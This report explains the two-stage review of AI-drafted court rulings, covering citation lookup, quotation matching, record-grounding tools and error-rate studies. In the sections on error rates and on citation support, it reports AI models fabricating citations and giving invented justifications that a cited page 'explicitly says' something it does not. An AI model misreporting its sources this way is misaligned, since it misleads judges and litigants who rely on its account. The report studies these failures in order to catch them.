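# Two-stage review of AI-drafted court decisions: technical screening and the judge's own review

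## How court decisions are drafted and where the two reviews fit

A court ruling is a judge's decision on a question raised by the parties to a case, usually with written reasons. Judges have had help with the writing for generations, and some now get it from artificial intelligence (AI) systems of the kind behind ChatGPT. An AI draft is all or part of a ruling that such a system has written and no judge has yet adopted, so it binds nobody. People should check the draft before a judge signs it, and the check tends to have two parts. Technical screening covers questions that have a right answer, such as whether a cited case exists, whether a quotation matches its source, and whether a sum adds up. Substantive review is the judge's own assessment of the facts, the law, the reasoning and the outcome.

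The two reviews are easier to understand alongside the ordinary way of producing a ruling, because an AI draft mostly replaces a draft that someone else used to write.

### From filing to docket entry

The *Law Clerk Handbook* (2020), a guide for new staff from the US federal courts' education agency, the Federal Judicial Center, sets out the steps of a civil case. A plaintiff files a complaint, which states what the defendant allegedly did and what the plaintiff wants from the court. The clerk of court, who runs the registry, opens a case file and a docket sheet, which lists everything that happens in the case, and a judge is assigned at random. The defendant can answer the complaint or file a motion, which is a request that the judge rule on a particular point. In a motion to dismiss, the defendant often argues that the plaintiff is not legally entitled to anything even if everything in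 the complaint is true.

The other side responds, and both sides argue the law in written briefs. The judge must decide on the record, which includes these papers and any exhibits, sworn statements and transcripts. Some motions get a hearing, with witnesses or only argument from the lawyers, but many are decided without one. The judge may announce the decision on the spot. Otherwise the judge takes the motion "under submission" and someone has to write an order. An order needs a factual or legal basis and a statement of what the court is doing and what the parties must do. It may be a single word, "granted" or "denied", or as long as an opinion after a trial. The order remains a draft until the judge signs it and the clerk of court enters it on the docket. The clerk also notifies the lawyers.

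Fewer than 2% of federal civil actions ever reach trial, so a great deal of judicial writing concerns motions.

### Who writes the first draft

Law clerks, rather than judges, write most first drafts of decisions in the federal courts. Clerks are lawyers, often recent graduates, who research and write for one judge. According to *Court Officers and Staff*, the Federal Judicial Center's history of court personnel, early clerks did legal research, checked citations and ran errands, whereas today's clerks typically draft opinions.

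In 2006, Peppers, Giles and Tainer-Parkins sent a questionnaire to all of the roughly 956 federal district judges, who run federal trials, and 311 replied (*Inside Judicial Chambers*, 2008). Of those, 303 (97%) had their clerks draft memos and orders on dispositive motions, the ones that can end a case. The researchers had expected practice to vary widely between chambers, but it did not. They did not ask whether the judge told the clerk the outcome before the clerk began to write, an omission that matters for this report.

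Shira Scheindlin, a former federal judge in New York, says that most judges have a law clerk write the first draft of a decision. She described the routine in *Who—or what—is to blame for 2 federal judges' error-filled withdrawn opinions?*, an ABA Journal article on the rulings that Judges Julien Neals and Henry Wingate had to withdraw. The judge talks through each issue with the clerk, the clerk writes the draft, and the judge reviews it carefully and often edits it heavily. Richard Posner, a well-known appeals judge, always wrote his own first drafts and believed that only a handful of federal judges did the same, according to a former clerk's blog post, *Law Clerks, Judicial Power, and the Code of Silence* (2018).

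A court may also employ research attorneys to examine filings and prepare memos or drafts for its judges, which helps where judges have no clerks of their own. A judge who has ruled from the bench may direct the winning party's lawyer to write the order, and some judges have the lawyers submit proposed findings of fact after a trial without a jury. The Federal Judicial Center tells law clerks to make sure the losing side agrees that such a document matches the ruling, and to check its substance against the judge's directions. This is probably the closest older parallel to reviewing an AI draft, since nobody in chambers wrote the text. The parallel is imperfect because a lawyer who puts a false citation in a proposed order risks punishment and has an opponent ready to object.

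### Where an AI draft enters

A judge can get an AI draft before or after deciding the case. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, told Wu (2026), in *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*, that in areas of law he knows well, he sometimes settles on his judgment and then has an AI tool write the ruling. Christopher Patterson, the chief judge of a Florida trial circuit, described the draft more as a starting point, to which a judge adds facts, case law and findings. Patterson, Rodriguez and Samantha Jessner, a Los Angeles judge who is testing a drafting tool in her court's pilot, all said that they do not let AI decide how they rule. The order still matters, because a judge who reads the draft before deciding sees its answer first and has no decision of their own to compare it with.

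In *The Order of Work*, Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge, proposes building the sequence of work into the software. In his design, the system organises the record without weighing the merits. The judge, who has also read the record, then discusses a neutral memo on the case and sets a direction. The drafting tools unlock only after the judge has done this.

AI may also draft a tentative ruling, which the parties see before the judge makes it final. Ehrlich (2026), in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, wrote that AI could already read both sides' motion papers and produce such a ruling, and that overburdened courts would find it hard to resist using it. Tentative rulings at least give the lawyers a chance to object to mistakes before the decision is final.

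The court's technical staff, its IT and data employees, select, configure, test and log the AI system. In New York's state courts, a technology division controls which AI tools judges and employees may use. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that the division's approval means a product is technologically safe, not that it suits any particular task. Someone else has to assess whether the tool writes sound rulings, though a busy judge might assume the approval covers this.

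### How many judges use AI to draft

On the best available count, very few US federal judges use AI to draft decisions. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), which Judge Rodriguez co-authored, reports a survey run from Northwestern University in December 2025. The survey randomly sampled 502 of 1,738 judges, in proportion to the four main types of federal judge, and 112 replied (22.3%).

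More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Of the 110 judges who answered the question about tasks, 30% used AI for legal research, but only two (1.8%) used it to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions, and three (2.7%) to edit them. With counts that small, the true share of judges who draft with AI could plausibly be a fraction of 1% or as much as 6%.

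The figure may be too low. The survey relied on judges to report what others in their chambers do, and some wrote that they did not know. One said that mostly the law clerks used AI tools. Fifteen judges reported using particular AI tools, then said a few questions later that they do not use AI in their work. But judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, which would make the figure too high. The answers are also a year old and cover only federal judges, while most American judges sit in state courts.

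A third of the judges permit their chambers staff to use AI, about a fifth formally prohibit it, and about a quarter have no official policy. Several allow it for research but not for writing, and one encourages AI use but has a firm rule against AI generating the content of orders or opinions.

### The two reviews on one invented motion

Suppose that Ana Ruiz, a warehouse worker, sues Harlow Freight for unpaid wages. She worked her last shift on 3 March 2024, the law gives her two years to sue, and she files her complaint on 12 March 2026, nine days late. But she alleges that Harlow altered her time records and that she found out only in June 2024. In this invented state, the two-year period does not run while an employer hides the wrongdoing. Harlow moves to dismiss the case as too late, and Ruiz responds. The judge, who has not yet decided how to rule, has an AI system draft a decision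 from the parties' filings.

The draft grants the motion. It contains three errors:

- One of the four cases it cites does not exist. This is a fabricated citation, often called a hallucination.
- It gives the delay as nineteen days.
- It rejects the argument about altered records because Ruiz has offered no proof, and it supports this with a real case, accurately quoted, in which a worker lost for lack of proof. But that worker lost after a trial. On a motion to dismiss, the judge has to assume that the facts in the complaint are true, so Ruiz does not need proof yet.

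A law clerk does the technical screening. She looks up each citation in a legal database and deletes one because she can't find the case. She compares the quotations with their sources, and they match. She recounts the days and changes nineteen to nine. The draft's citations are now real and its quotations are exact, but the ruling is still wrong.

The judge then does the substantive review. She reads the complaint and Ruiz's response, opens the case about proof, sees that it was decided after a trial, and concludes that the motion must fail. She rewrites the order to deny the motion and signs it. The clerk of court enters the order on the docket, and Ruiz's case continues.

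In practice, the two reviews can overlap. A clerk who opens the old case to check a quotation may well notice the trial, and a judge may recognise that a citation looks odd. But courts can't count on judges to spot bad citations. One judge, who reported having between 3,500 and 5,500 cases at a time, told Jaitley and colleagues that a judge in that position would probably miss invented cases in lawyers' briefs unless the opposing lawyer pointed them out.

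No court appears to have a written rule that names technical screening and substantive review as two stages. The pattern comes from practice and from individual judges' guidance. *From Process to Evidence* reports that an advisory committee to New York's courts says judges may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment, and should independently validate the output. The committee does not divide this validation into steps. According to the ABA Journal, Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, and her clerks use AI to look for hallucinated cases before orders go out, which is effectively technical screening. *AI in Chambers* (Schlegel, 2025), which is one judge's advice, separates error checking from drafting. In the error-checking phase, chambers log the AI's mistakes and identify factual assertions that the record does not support. This division of work is much older than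 AI, since law clerks were checking citations a century ago while judges made the decisions.

### Terms for judging a review

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The judge in the Ruiz case would show it if she signed the dismissal because the draft looked finished and its citations had passed the technical screening. A milder version occurs with drafts written by people. One judge in the Northwestern survey worried that when editing employees' work, "I'll gloss over some nuance that I would have caught" by doing the work alone, and thought AI multiplied the risk.

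Anchoring is the influence of a first proposed answer on a later judgment. It can also occur without a machine. Molloy (2019), writing about law clerks, mentions a general notion that whoever looks at a legal problem first can influence the decision. Anchoring and automation bias can both lead a judge to sign a bad order, but they call for different precautions. Deciding before opening the draft, as Rodriguez does, should reduce anchoring. It does less to stop a judge who has the right outcome in mind from accepting the AI's bad reasons for it.

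Over-reliance means accepting a wrong AI output on a point the reviewer would have got right alone. Ruiz's judge has over-relied on the draft if she signs the dismissal after reading it but would have denied the motion from the papers alone, though not if she would have made the same mistake unaided. Telling these cases apart requires a comparison with people who worked without the draft.

Grounding means tying each statement in a draft to a passage in the case file or a legal source that a reader can open. Some judges already require this of their clerks. The Federal Judicial Center gives the example "(Smith dep. p. 10)", which points the judge to page 10 of Smith's sworn testimony to read the statement in context. Grounding makes checking quicker, but somebody still has to open the source and think about it, since even the worst error in the Ruiz draft had a good citation.

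The detection rate, which researchers also call recall, is the share of errors that a review finds. Ruiz's law clerk found two out of three, or 67%. The error she missed would have made Ruiz lose her case, so a detection rate is of little use without a description of the errors the review missed.

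## Errors in AI drafts and which review could find them

The law clerk in the Ruiz example caught two of the draft's three errors. Errors differ in the work it takes to find them. A reviewer can find lookup errors by looking something up, such as whether a case exists. Finding reading errors requires opening a source and reading it. Finding judgment errors requires legal judgment about the dispute as a whole.

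A reviewer can find a lookup error with a database, a docket sheet or a calculator, but only by looking up the right thing. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) sorted the citation errors in real court filings. One lawyer had combined the name of a Pennsylvania case with the database number of a federal case from New York. The number leads to a real decision, so a checker who doesn't compare the names will miss the error.

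Their examples also include a reading error. A lawyer in a defamation case wrote that a Pennsylvania court had required plaintiffs to show the exact content and origin of the offending statements. The decision exists, but it contains nothing on that point.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives an example of a judgment error. Someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks an AI system whether they have 30 days to appeal. The system answers yes and cites the federal rule that gives 30 days. The rule is real, current and on the right subject, but the next part of it gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Checking the citation won't reveal the mistake, because the cited part does give 30 days, so the reviewer has to consider who the parties are.

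The other examples in this table are invented.

| Error | Example | Review that should catch it | Why the other review would probably miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup: fabricated case | *Marsh v. Tidewater Freight* (2017), which no database contains | Technical screening | The name sounds ordinary, and the judge is thinking about the argument |
| Lookup: false quotation | Quotation marks around the AI's own paraphrase of a real opinion | Technical screening | The paraphrase gets the law right, so nothing strikes the judge as odd |
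| Lookup: wrong party, date or sum | An award of $14,200 where the listed amounts add up to $12,400 | Technical screening | The judge considers whether the money is owed and trusts the addition |
| Lookup: leftover AI text or instructions | "Make the tone more neutral" above the first paragraph | Technical screening | The judge would probably notice it too, unless she skims |
| Reading: unsupported citation | A case about written contracts, used as authority on spoken ones | Substantive review, or a clerk whose job includes reading every cited case | Screening confirms only that the case exists |
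| Reading: distorted testimony | A witness said she usually locked the gate, but in the draft she locked it that night | Substantive review, or a clerk who checks the transcript | The page number is correct, so a quick check passes it |
| Judgment: unanswered argument | A tenant argues that the landlord agreed to late rent, and the draft ignores it | Substantive review | Every sentence in the draft is true, so screening has nothing to look up |
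| Judgment: wrong legal test | Ruiz loses a motion to dismiss for lack of proof | Substantive review | The test is real and the quotation exact |
| Judgment: missed exception | 30 days to appeal against a federal agency | Substantive review | The 30-day rule is genuine and in force |
| Judgment: credibility finding no one made | "The driver was evasive", when the judge had formed no view of the driver | Substantive review | The driver did testify, and no document records what the judge thought |
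| Judgment: reasons that do not support the outcome | The reasons blame both sides equally, but one side must pay all the costs | Substantive review | Each sentence passes on its own, though an attentive clerk might spot the clash |

Omissions are hard to find because the reviewer is looking for something that isn't in the draft. *From Process to Evidence* contrasts them with errors visible in the text, and argues that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work the tool was meant to do. That is a little too strong for court rulings, because a clerk or judge can check the draft against each argument in the parties' briefs without researching the case again. But if the draft omits a controlling precedent that neither side cited, the reviewer does have to redo the research to find it.

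### Why reading errors fall between the two reviews

Suppose a clerk's checklist covers whether each case exists and whether each quotation is exact. A real case cited for a point it does not support passes both checks. The clerk then sends the draft to the judge with a note that the citations are fine, and the judge may take this to mean that somebody has read the cases. Both reviewers can therefore follow their instructions without anyone reading the cases.

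The work involved makes this more likely. Confirming that a case exists takes a minute or so, but reading it closely enough to know what it decided may take half an hour, and a draft may cite twenty cases. Summaries of testimony take even more work to check, and judges often want them precisely to avoid rereading hundreds of pages of transcript.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, call an answer "misgrounded" when it cites a source that does not support it. They consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. In one of their examples, a research tool from the legal publisher LexisNexis gave a legal standard for abortion laws that the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. The tool's citation led to a different case that described the old standard and that no court had overturned, so a check on whether the cited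 case was still valid would have found no problem.

Another difficulty is that a case may support only a narrower version of the sentence that cites it, whereas a sum is either right or wrong. Taranukhin and Shwartz propose seven labels for the relation between a claim and its source, including direct support, partial support and contradiction. When they tested the labels on 18 short answers they had written themselves, partial support was common. A clerk could reasonably leave a partly supported sentence for the judge to weigh, while the judge assumes that the clerk would have raised any problem. Software can find some of these errors, but the simplest remedy is for the judge to say who reads the cited cases.

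### Judge Rodriguez's test on a Texas voting-rights trial

Judge Xavier Rodriguez tested AI drafting on a trial he had already decided, which let him compare the drafts with his own work. The case, *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, challenged about two dozen provisions of Texas's 2021 election law and involved about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of trial transcript. Rodriguez described the test in *Judging AI* (2025). His chambers loaded the evidence, the briefs and his earlier orders into Merlin, a document-search product that at the time ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from 2024. He left out his published ruling on the same question so it could not influence the drafts. He never filed the drafts.

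Rodriguez first asked the tool for findings of fact and conclusions of law on a single claim, that a restriction on paid canvassing in the presence of mail-in ballots violated the plaintiffs' freedom of speech. The tool produced 12 pages, of which only two or three were relevant. The rest covered other parts of the election law and parties who were not challenging the canvassing restriction, including some who were no longer in the case. A clerk with the docket sheet could have removed the parties who had left the case. More seriously, the discussion of standing, a party's right to bring a claim, listed general ways in which organisations can show standing but did not work out which of these plaintiffs had standing to challenge this provision.

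The draft applied the same legal test as Rodriguez, strict scrutiny, which is the hardest for a government to satisfy. But Rodriguez suspects that the tool chose it because the plaintiffs, who wanted that test, had filed more briefs than the defendants. Merlin had no legal database to work from. If he is right, the draft was correct by luck, and checking its text would not have shown this. In a case where the losing side had filed more briefs, the same weakness could produce the wrong test.

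For the second attempt, Rodriguez asked only for facts. In his prompt, he named the plaintiffs and defendants, defined the provision, listed the topics and requested as many citations to testimony as possible. He found the resulting 10 pages impressive. The draft gave examples of what organisations had stopped doing, such as a teachers' union that had replaced much of its canvassing with texts, letters and phone calls. It also included testimony that showed how vague the law was, including that of a state official who could not say how close a canvasser had to be for an interaction to count as "in-person".

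This test is good evidence that a judge who knows the case can get a useful factual draft, even from a model that is now old, but it is weaker evidence about a judge who has not yet decided. Rodriguez acknowledges that he had to "bake some judgments and assumptions about the facts and claims" into the prompt. It asked for examples of witnesses' confusion and for conclusions showing how the restriction had limited the plaintiffs' speech, but not for testimony that the law was clear or that the groups had carried on as before. The omission did no harm in a test run after the ruling, but a judge who used the same prompt before deciding would get a one-sided account, even if every citation were accurate.

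The examples Rodriguez quotes also include two groups, OCA-Greater Houston and FIEL, that were not among the five plaintiffs he had told the tool to describe. Their testimony may still have been relevant to the effect on speech, but someone who knows the case has to decide that, and a citation check would not flag their inclusion. Rodriguez calls the examples specific and accurate but gives no count of errors, so we can't calculate an error rate from the test.

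At the time, Rodriguez wrote that he would not use AI to draft orders for filing, but by April 2026 he had begun using it to help with them, according to Minnesota Lawyer (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) quotes the appeals court's February opinion in the Texas case, which refers to a newspaper interview about AI use in a Texas election case. The court was uncertain whether the judge had meant the case before it, but it warned that the public must not come to think that federal judges outsource their judgment to AI.

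### How often legal AI tools make errors

The best-known error rates are out of date. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on just over 200 questions. Between 17% and 33% of the answers contained false information or cited a source that did not support them. A 2026 post on the legal research site beSpacific, *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?*, advises caution with these figures because the products appear to be older versions. But newer products still make mistakes. The same post cites an April 2026 decision in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a more recent Thomson Reuters tool.

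Lawyers make mistakes too. In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), evaluators graded answers to 200 US legal research questions without knowing whether each came from one of four AI products or from a lawyer working without generative AI. The products scored 78–81% for accuracy. Their overall scores, which also counted sources and presentation, were 74–78%, compared with 69% for the lawyers, who may have lost points for writing shorter answers. Scores were 14 points lower on average for questions that involved more than one jurisdiction. According to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*, the market leaders did not take part.

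Many legal tools search a collection of documents and then write an answer from what they find. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) compared eight such systems on European data protection law and a national civil code. The best system, which used OpenAI's GPT-5, made at least one claim that the evidence did not support in 8% of its answers on the civil code and 20% on data protection. With a different search method, the same model's figures rose to 22% and 36%. Knowing which AI model a drafting tool uses is therefore not enough for a court to estimate how often the tool will be wrong.

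Longer drafts are also likely to contain more errors. In the best system's answers on data protection, only 1.5% of claims lacked support, but the average answer made about 18 claims. If that rate carried over to a ruling with 100 claims, the draft would contain one or two unsupported claims on average. A reviewer who checked only a few sentences would probably miss them.

Progress on fabricated citations has been uneven. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight ChatGPT models released between 2023 and 2025. About 25% of citations from the earliest models were fabricated or had the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 model, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, the newest they tested. Newer models also cite more cases per document and choose less famous ones, so their citations take longer to check. Error rates also vary by type of source. In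 *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), 66.9% of references to precedents were hallucinated, compared with 14.8% of references to statutes.

AI models also make mistakes on recent changes in the law. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 correctly answered all 20 questions on two settled areas of contract law, but only seven of ten on a 2018 amendment and related cases. Ten questions are too few to give a reliable error rate, but *PLawBench* (2026) found a similar problem in 200 low-scoring case analyses, where GPT-5.2 often missed important legal provisions or cited the wrong version.

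Newer models seem to have improved more at avoiding fabrication than at detecting omissions. *TriBench-Ko* (2026) tests models on court tasks based on Korean decisions, such as judging whether a summary is correct. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-5.4 scored 0.933 on items about fabricated content, up from 0.843 for the older GPT-4o. On items with an important omission, it scored 0.533, little better than chance, up from 0.487 for GPT-4o. A smaller model accepted a summary that correctly reported that a contract was void but left out why the Supreme Court had rejected the lower court's reasoning. The omission scores measure whether a model detects an omission, not how often its own drafts omit something, although the two are probably related. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5.4 and may do better.

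Tests of complete rulings are rarer. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, entered three models in the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Official examiners graded the judgments that the models wrote. GPT-4.1 scored 37 out of 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 30 and Bielik, a small Polish model, 8. The pass mark was 50, and all three got no points for their use of legal provisions. The examiners found errors of every kind:

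- a judgment dated before the appeal it decided
- articles of law that do not exist
- arguments left unanswered
- an order on costs that did not match the reasons

GPT-4.1 was about 98% accurate when extracting details such as appeal dates and fees from 101 past cases, which was evidently much easier for it than writing a sound judgment. Claude 4 Sonnet reached a largely correct result, but it gave inconsistent reasons and misread key provisions.

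## Automated checks of citations, quotations and the case record

Software can do much of the technical screening and attempt some of the reading that clerks and judges each tend to leave to the other. It is most reliable at looking things up and least reliable at deciding what a source means.

### Looking up citations

The US case citation "576 U.S. 644" refers to page 644 of volume 576 of the Supreme Court's official reports. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* describes a service for looking up such citations in CourtListener, the organisation's free database of court decisions. A court can submit about 50 pages of text at a time. The software picks out anything formatted as a citation, corrects known typos in the abbreviations, and searches for each one among some 18 million citations. It reports whether it found one matching decision, several or none. It also reports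 when it doesn't recognise the series of law reports, as with "33 Umbrella 422".

When the service matches a citation, someone still has to compare the case names. The service doesn't look up statutes, law journals or shorthand such as "id.", which refers back to the source just cited. It also stops searching after 250 citations and marks the rest as not looked up.

A failed lookup is harder to interpret because the database may be incomplete. LawSites' *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025) describes a reviewer's test of a commercial checker that uses CourtListener. The checker caught the citations the reviewer had made up. But it gave the same "not found" message for genuine decisions cited only by their number in Westlaw, a subscription database, and it rejected others because the brief had abbreviated the case names.

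AI agents, which can search and open documents over many steps, handle gaps in the database better but still make mistakes. Liu and colleagues gave several agents 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of them, one running on GPT-5 flagged 25%, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, flagged 11%. The better agents searched other sources. In one case, the GPT-5 agent searched the web and found a federal court document that quoted the missing citation.

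For this reason, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of citations written by AI models, records a legal citation that CourtListener can't match as "unverifiable" rather than fabricated. Courts would do well to make the same distinction. Ruiz's clerk deleted a citation because she couldn't find the case. That would have been hasty if she had searched only a free database.

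The lookup can also happen before a clerk sees the draft. According to *CourtListener is now available inside Claude* (O'Diah, 2026), Claude and other AI agents can now query the CourtListener database directly and verify citations.

### Matching quotations

To check a quotation, software searches the cited source for the quoted words and returns either their location or a warning that they don't appear. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gives an example from a court filing that quoted *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a 2003 decision. The case exists and the citation is correct, so a citation lookup would pass it, but the opinion doesn't contain the quoted words.

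It is difficult to decide how closely a quotation must match its source. Lawyers legitimately alter quotations with brackets and ellipses, and scanned opinions contain stray spaces and broken words. A search that requires an exact match flags all of these, but a looser search may pass a quotation in which "may" has become "must". The software also needs a usable copy of the source. About a fifth of the opinions that Liu and colleagues' agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

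When those conditions are met, this check can be better than a human proofreader. The same agents found errors in appeal briefs that lawyers filed before 2022, including "jurisdiction over all" where the source had "jurisdiction of all". But a quotation can match its source exactly and still mislead, like the one about proof in the Ruiz draft.

### Testing whether a citation supports the statement

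In this check, an AI model takes a sentence from the draft and the page it cites, and outputs whether the page supports the sentence, with a short reason. The check is meant to catch the reading errors that both reviews tend to miss.

Verma corrupted some of the citations in US court opinions and legal briefs, then tested whether 14 model set-ups could catch the errors. When Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, the models caught 93–100% of the errors. When the replacement was another case cited in the same opinion, and therefore on a related subject, they caught 74–93%. When Verma changed only the page number within the right case, they caught 37–61% in opinions and 52–83% in briefs.

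One of the altered citations, attached to a sentence about reading a company's statements in context, led to a page about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the page "explicitly says" something about context, in words that the page doesn't contain. About two-thirds of the GPT-5 misses that Verma examined had a similarly invented justification. A clerk who reads the model's justification instead of the page would probably be reassured.

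An ordinary text search would have caught many of these misses. When GPT-5 wrongly accepted a citation for a sentence containing a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the cited page 92% of the time. It therefore makes sense to run the quotation check first and give the model only the citations that pass.

A wrong page number is usually a minor fault in a ruling, since the case may still support the point. Verma used wrong page numbers because they separate a model that reads the page from one that only recognises the topic. The 74–93% figure for related cases is probably more worrying for courts, because when an AI draft cites a real case for the wrong point, that case will usually be on the right subject.

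### Missed errors and false alarms

Liu and colleagues tested all these citation checks together. They built a set of 1,300 short passages, mostly from appeal briefs. About a quarter of the citations contained an error, and most of these errors were planted. The table shows the share of errors that three of their agents found in the test portion.

| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Code (Opus 4.8) | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
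|---|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Name and number belong to different cases | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| Quotation altered by a word or two | 95% | 72% | 79% |
| Case does not support the statement | 83% | 66% | 60% |
| Wrong page number | 53% | 4% | 19% |
| **All errors** | 84% | 63% | 67% |
| **Share of flags that were correct** | 41% | 76% | 17% |

GPT-5 found the most errors, but about three in five of its flags were false alarms. Claude Code raised far fewer false alarms but missed more than a third of the errors. A court with a clerk who can check every flag might prefer GPT-5's results, while a judge working alone might not get through them all.

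More than a third of GPT-5's misses happened because it reached its 30-step limit before checking everything. This is a bad sign for full rulings, since the typical passage in the test contained only two citations. A court would have to split a long draft or allow the agent much more time.

False alarms would also make up a larger share of the flags in practice, because a real draft should have fewer errors than the test passages. Suppose an AI draft contains 100 citations, five of them to the wrong page. At the rates Verma measured on court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 would find about two of the five and raise four false alarms. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning would find three and raise 12 false alarms. GPT-4o, an older model, would also find three but raise 33. With that many false alarms, few clerks would keep checking its flags carefully.

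Stricter instructions don't remove the trade-off between catching bad citations and wrongly flagging valid ones. When Verma told the models to confirm that quoted words appeared on the page and not to accept a citation merely because the topic matched, GPT-5.4's detection rate in opinions rose from 60% to 73%, but the share of valid citations it wrongly flagged rose from 13% to 20%. These detection rates may be slightly too low, because some altered citations could have supported the sentence by chance. Developers have released stronger models since these tests.

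### Tying facts to the record: the Default Assistant

A ruling also makes statements about the evidence, and software can try to link each one to a page in the case file. The most fully documented example is the Default Assistant, which checks case files against legal requirements but does not write judgments. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built it with judges and research attorneys at the Los Angeles County Superior Court and describe it in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026).

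A default judgment is one the plaintiff wins because the defendant never responded. The court's staff review as many as 30,000 requests for default judgments in debt collection cases each year, and research attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each. The tool covers cases brought by companies that buy old debts, and it checks seven requirements, such as whether the company has documented every sale of the debt. Another requirement is that the complaint must state the date of the last payment, sworn evidence must support that date, and the company must have sued within four years of it.

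For each part of a requirement, the tool works through the same steps:

1. Document-reading software from Microsoft turns the filings, some of which are scanned images, into text. It keeps tables intact.
2. The tool stores the text page by page and retrieves the four or ten pages closest in meaning to a search query written for that requirement. An average file has about 55 pages.
3. An AI model, GPT-4.1, extracts the quotations and tables that it needs to assess the requirement.
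4. Conventional software searches for each extract in the original file, ignoring spacing and tolerating small differences. When it finds the passage, it replaces the model's version with the words in the file. When it doesn't, it discards the extract.
5. Only then does GPT-4.1 write a recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a brief explanation that cites the surviving extracts.

In one case, the tool reported that the complaint gave a last payment date of 4 December 2022, and it quoted the sentence from page 2. The reviewer can open that page with the sentence highlighted. If any part of a requirement fails, the tool marks the whole requirement as not satisfied.

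A model that writes its conclusion before selecting evidence can then pick a quotation that seems to fit. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which models made fewer unsupported claims when they selected the evidence before writing.

Step 4 prevents invented quotations, but it can't detect whether the tool chose the right passage. If a bank statement on page 48 gives a different payment date and the tool never retrieves that page, the recommendation will rest on a genuine quotation and still be wrong. The developers found that retrieval rarely failed, but they had only 20 cases to develop the tool on. Step 4 can also miss scanning errors. If the software misreads a digit in a date, the search may find the same misreading, and the reviewer would have to notice the error on the page image.

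The tool matched the majority answer of trained law students 87% of the time on the last payment date, 89% on the debtor's address, and 98% on whether the file contained a proper sworn declaration. No case in that evaluation had a defective declaration, so the 98% shows only that the tool rarely raised false alarms. Its accuracy hardly changed when the researchers replaced defendants' names with ones that suggested a different race or gender.

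Research attorneys and judges would still make the decisions. In a test, law students who used the tool were faster and more accurate than those who did not. The team plans a year-long study at the court.

The same method could check an AI draft, with the draft's factual sentences in place of the seven requirements. This would probably be harder, because a contested ruling can depend on any fact in the file. Debt cases raise the same questions every time, so the developers could write and refine a search query for each one.

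### Contradictions, wrong names and sums

Some errors can be found from the draft and the docket alone. Software can extract the names, dates and amounts, compare them with the court's records and with each other, redo the calculations, and list any discrepancies for someone to resolve. It's safer to have an AI model find the numbers and a conventional program do the calculations, because the program won't make arithmetic mistakes. The result will still be wrong if the model supplies the wrong numbers.

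This check can find an error only when it conflicts with something else in the draft. The Ruiz draft gave the delay as nineteen days, which software could catch if the draft also contained the two dates. If the draft had the wrong filing date too, nineteen days might be consistent with the rest of the draft, and the error could be found only by checking the complaint.

AI models can also look for legal errors in a finished judgment. *AR-BENCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on Chinese criminal judgments, some with planted errors such as the wrong charge or a sentence outside the legal limits. Qwen3-Max, one of the best, correctly classified 92% of judgments as sound or flawed. GPT-5.1 classified 86% correctly, but LawLLM-7B, a small model built for legal work, managed only 26%, so a specialised legal model is not necessarily the better checker.

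The models were weakest on fines that the law sets as a multiple of the money involved in the crime. If the limit is five times the amount and the crime involved 10,000 yuan, a fine of 60,000 yuan is unlawful. To detect this error, a model has to find the right amount in the facts, multiply it and compare the result with the fine.

Detecting an error was also much easier than correcting it. Qwen3-Max's accuracy fell to 74% when it had to correct the judgment. On a sample of 150 judgments, people and Qwen3-Max detected errors about equally well, but people were clearly better at correcting them. This is a reason to have software flag problems and leave the rewriting to the clerk or judge.

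### Comparing the outcome with similar cases

Software can also compare a proposed outcome with what other courts have done. It retrieves past cases with similar facts, works out the usual range of outcomes, and flags a proposed outcome that falls outside it. If most comparable thefts led to between six and twelve months in prison, the software would flag a draft sentence of thirty months.

China has gone furthest with such automated checks. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) describe its Same Type Case Reference system and the software that Chinese courts use to find cases. Wang Rui's *基于大数据和人工智能技术的司法公正风险防控系统建设探讨* (2025) proposes a system for detecting risks to judicial fairness, including a component that analyses the results of judgments. The article presents a design by a telecoms company employee, so it isn't evidence that such a system finds real errors.

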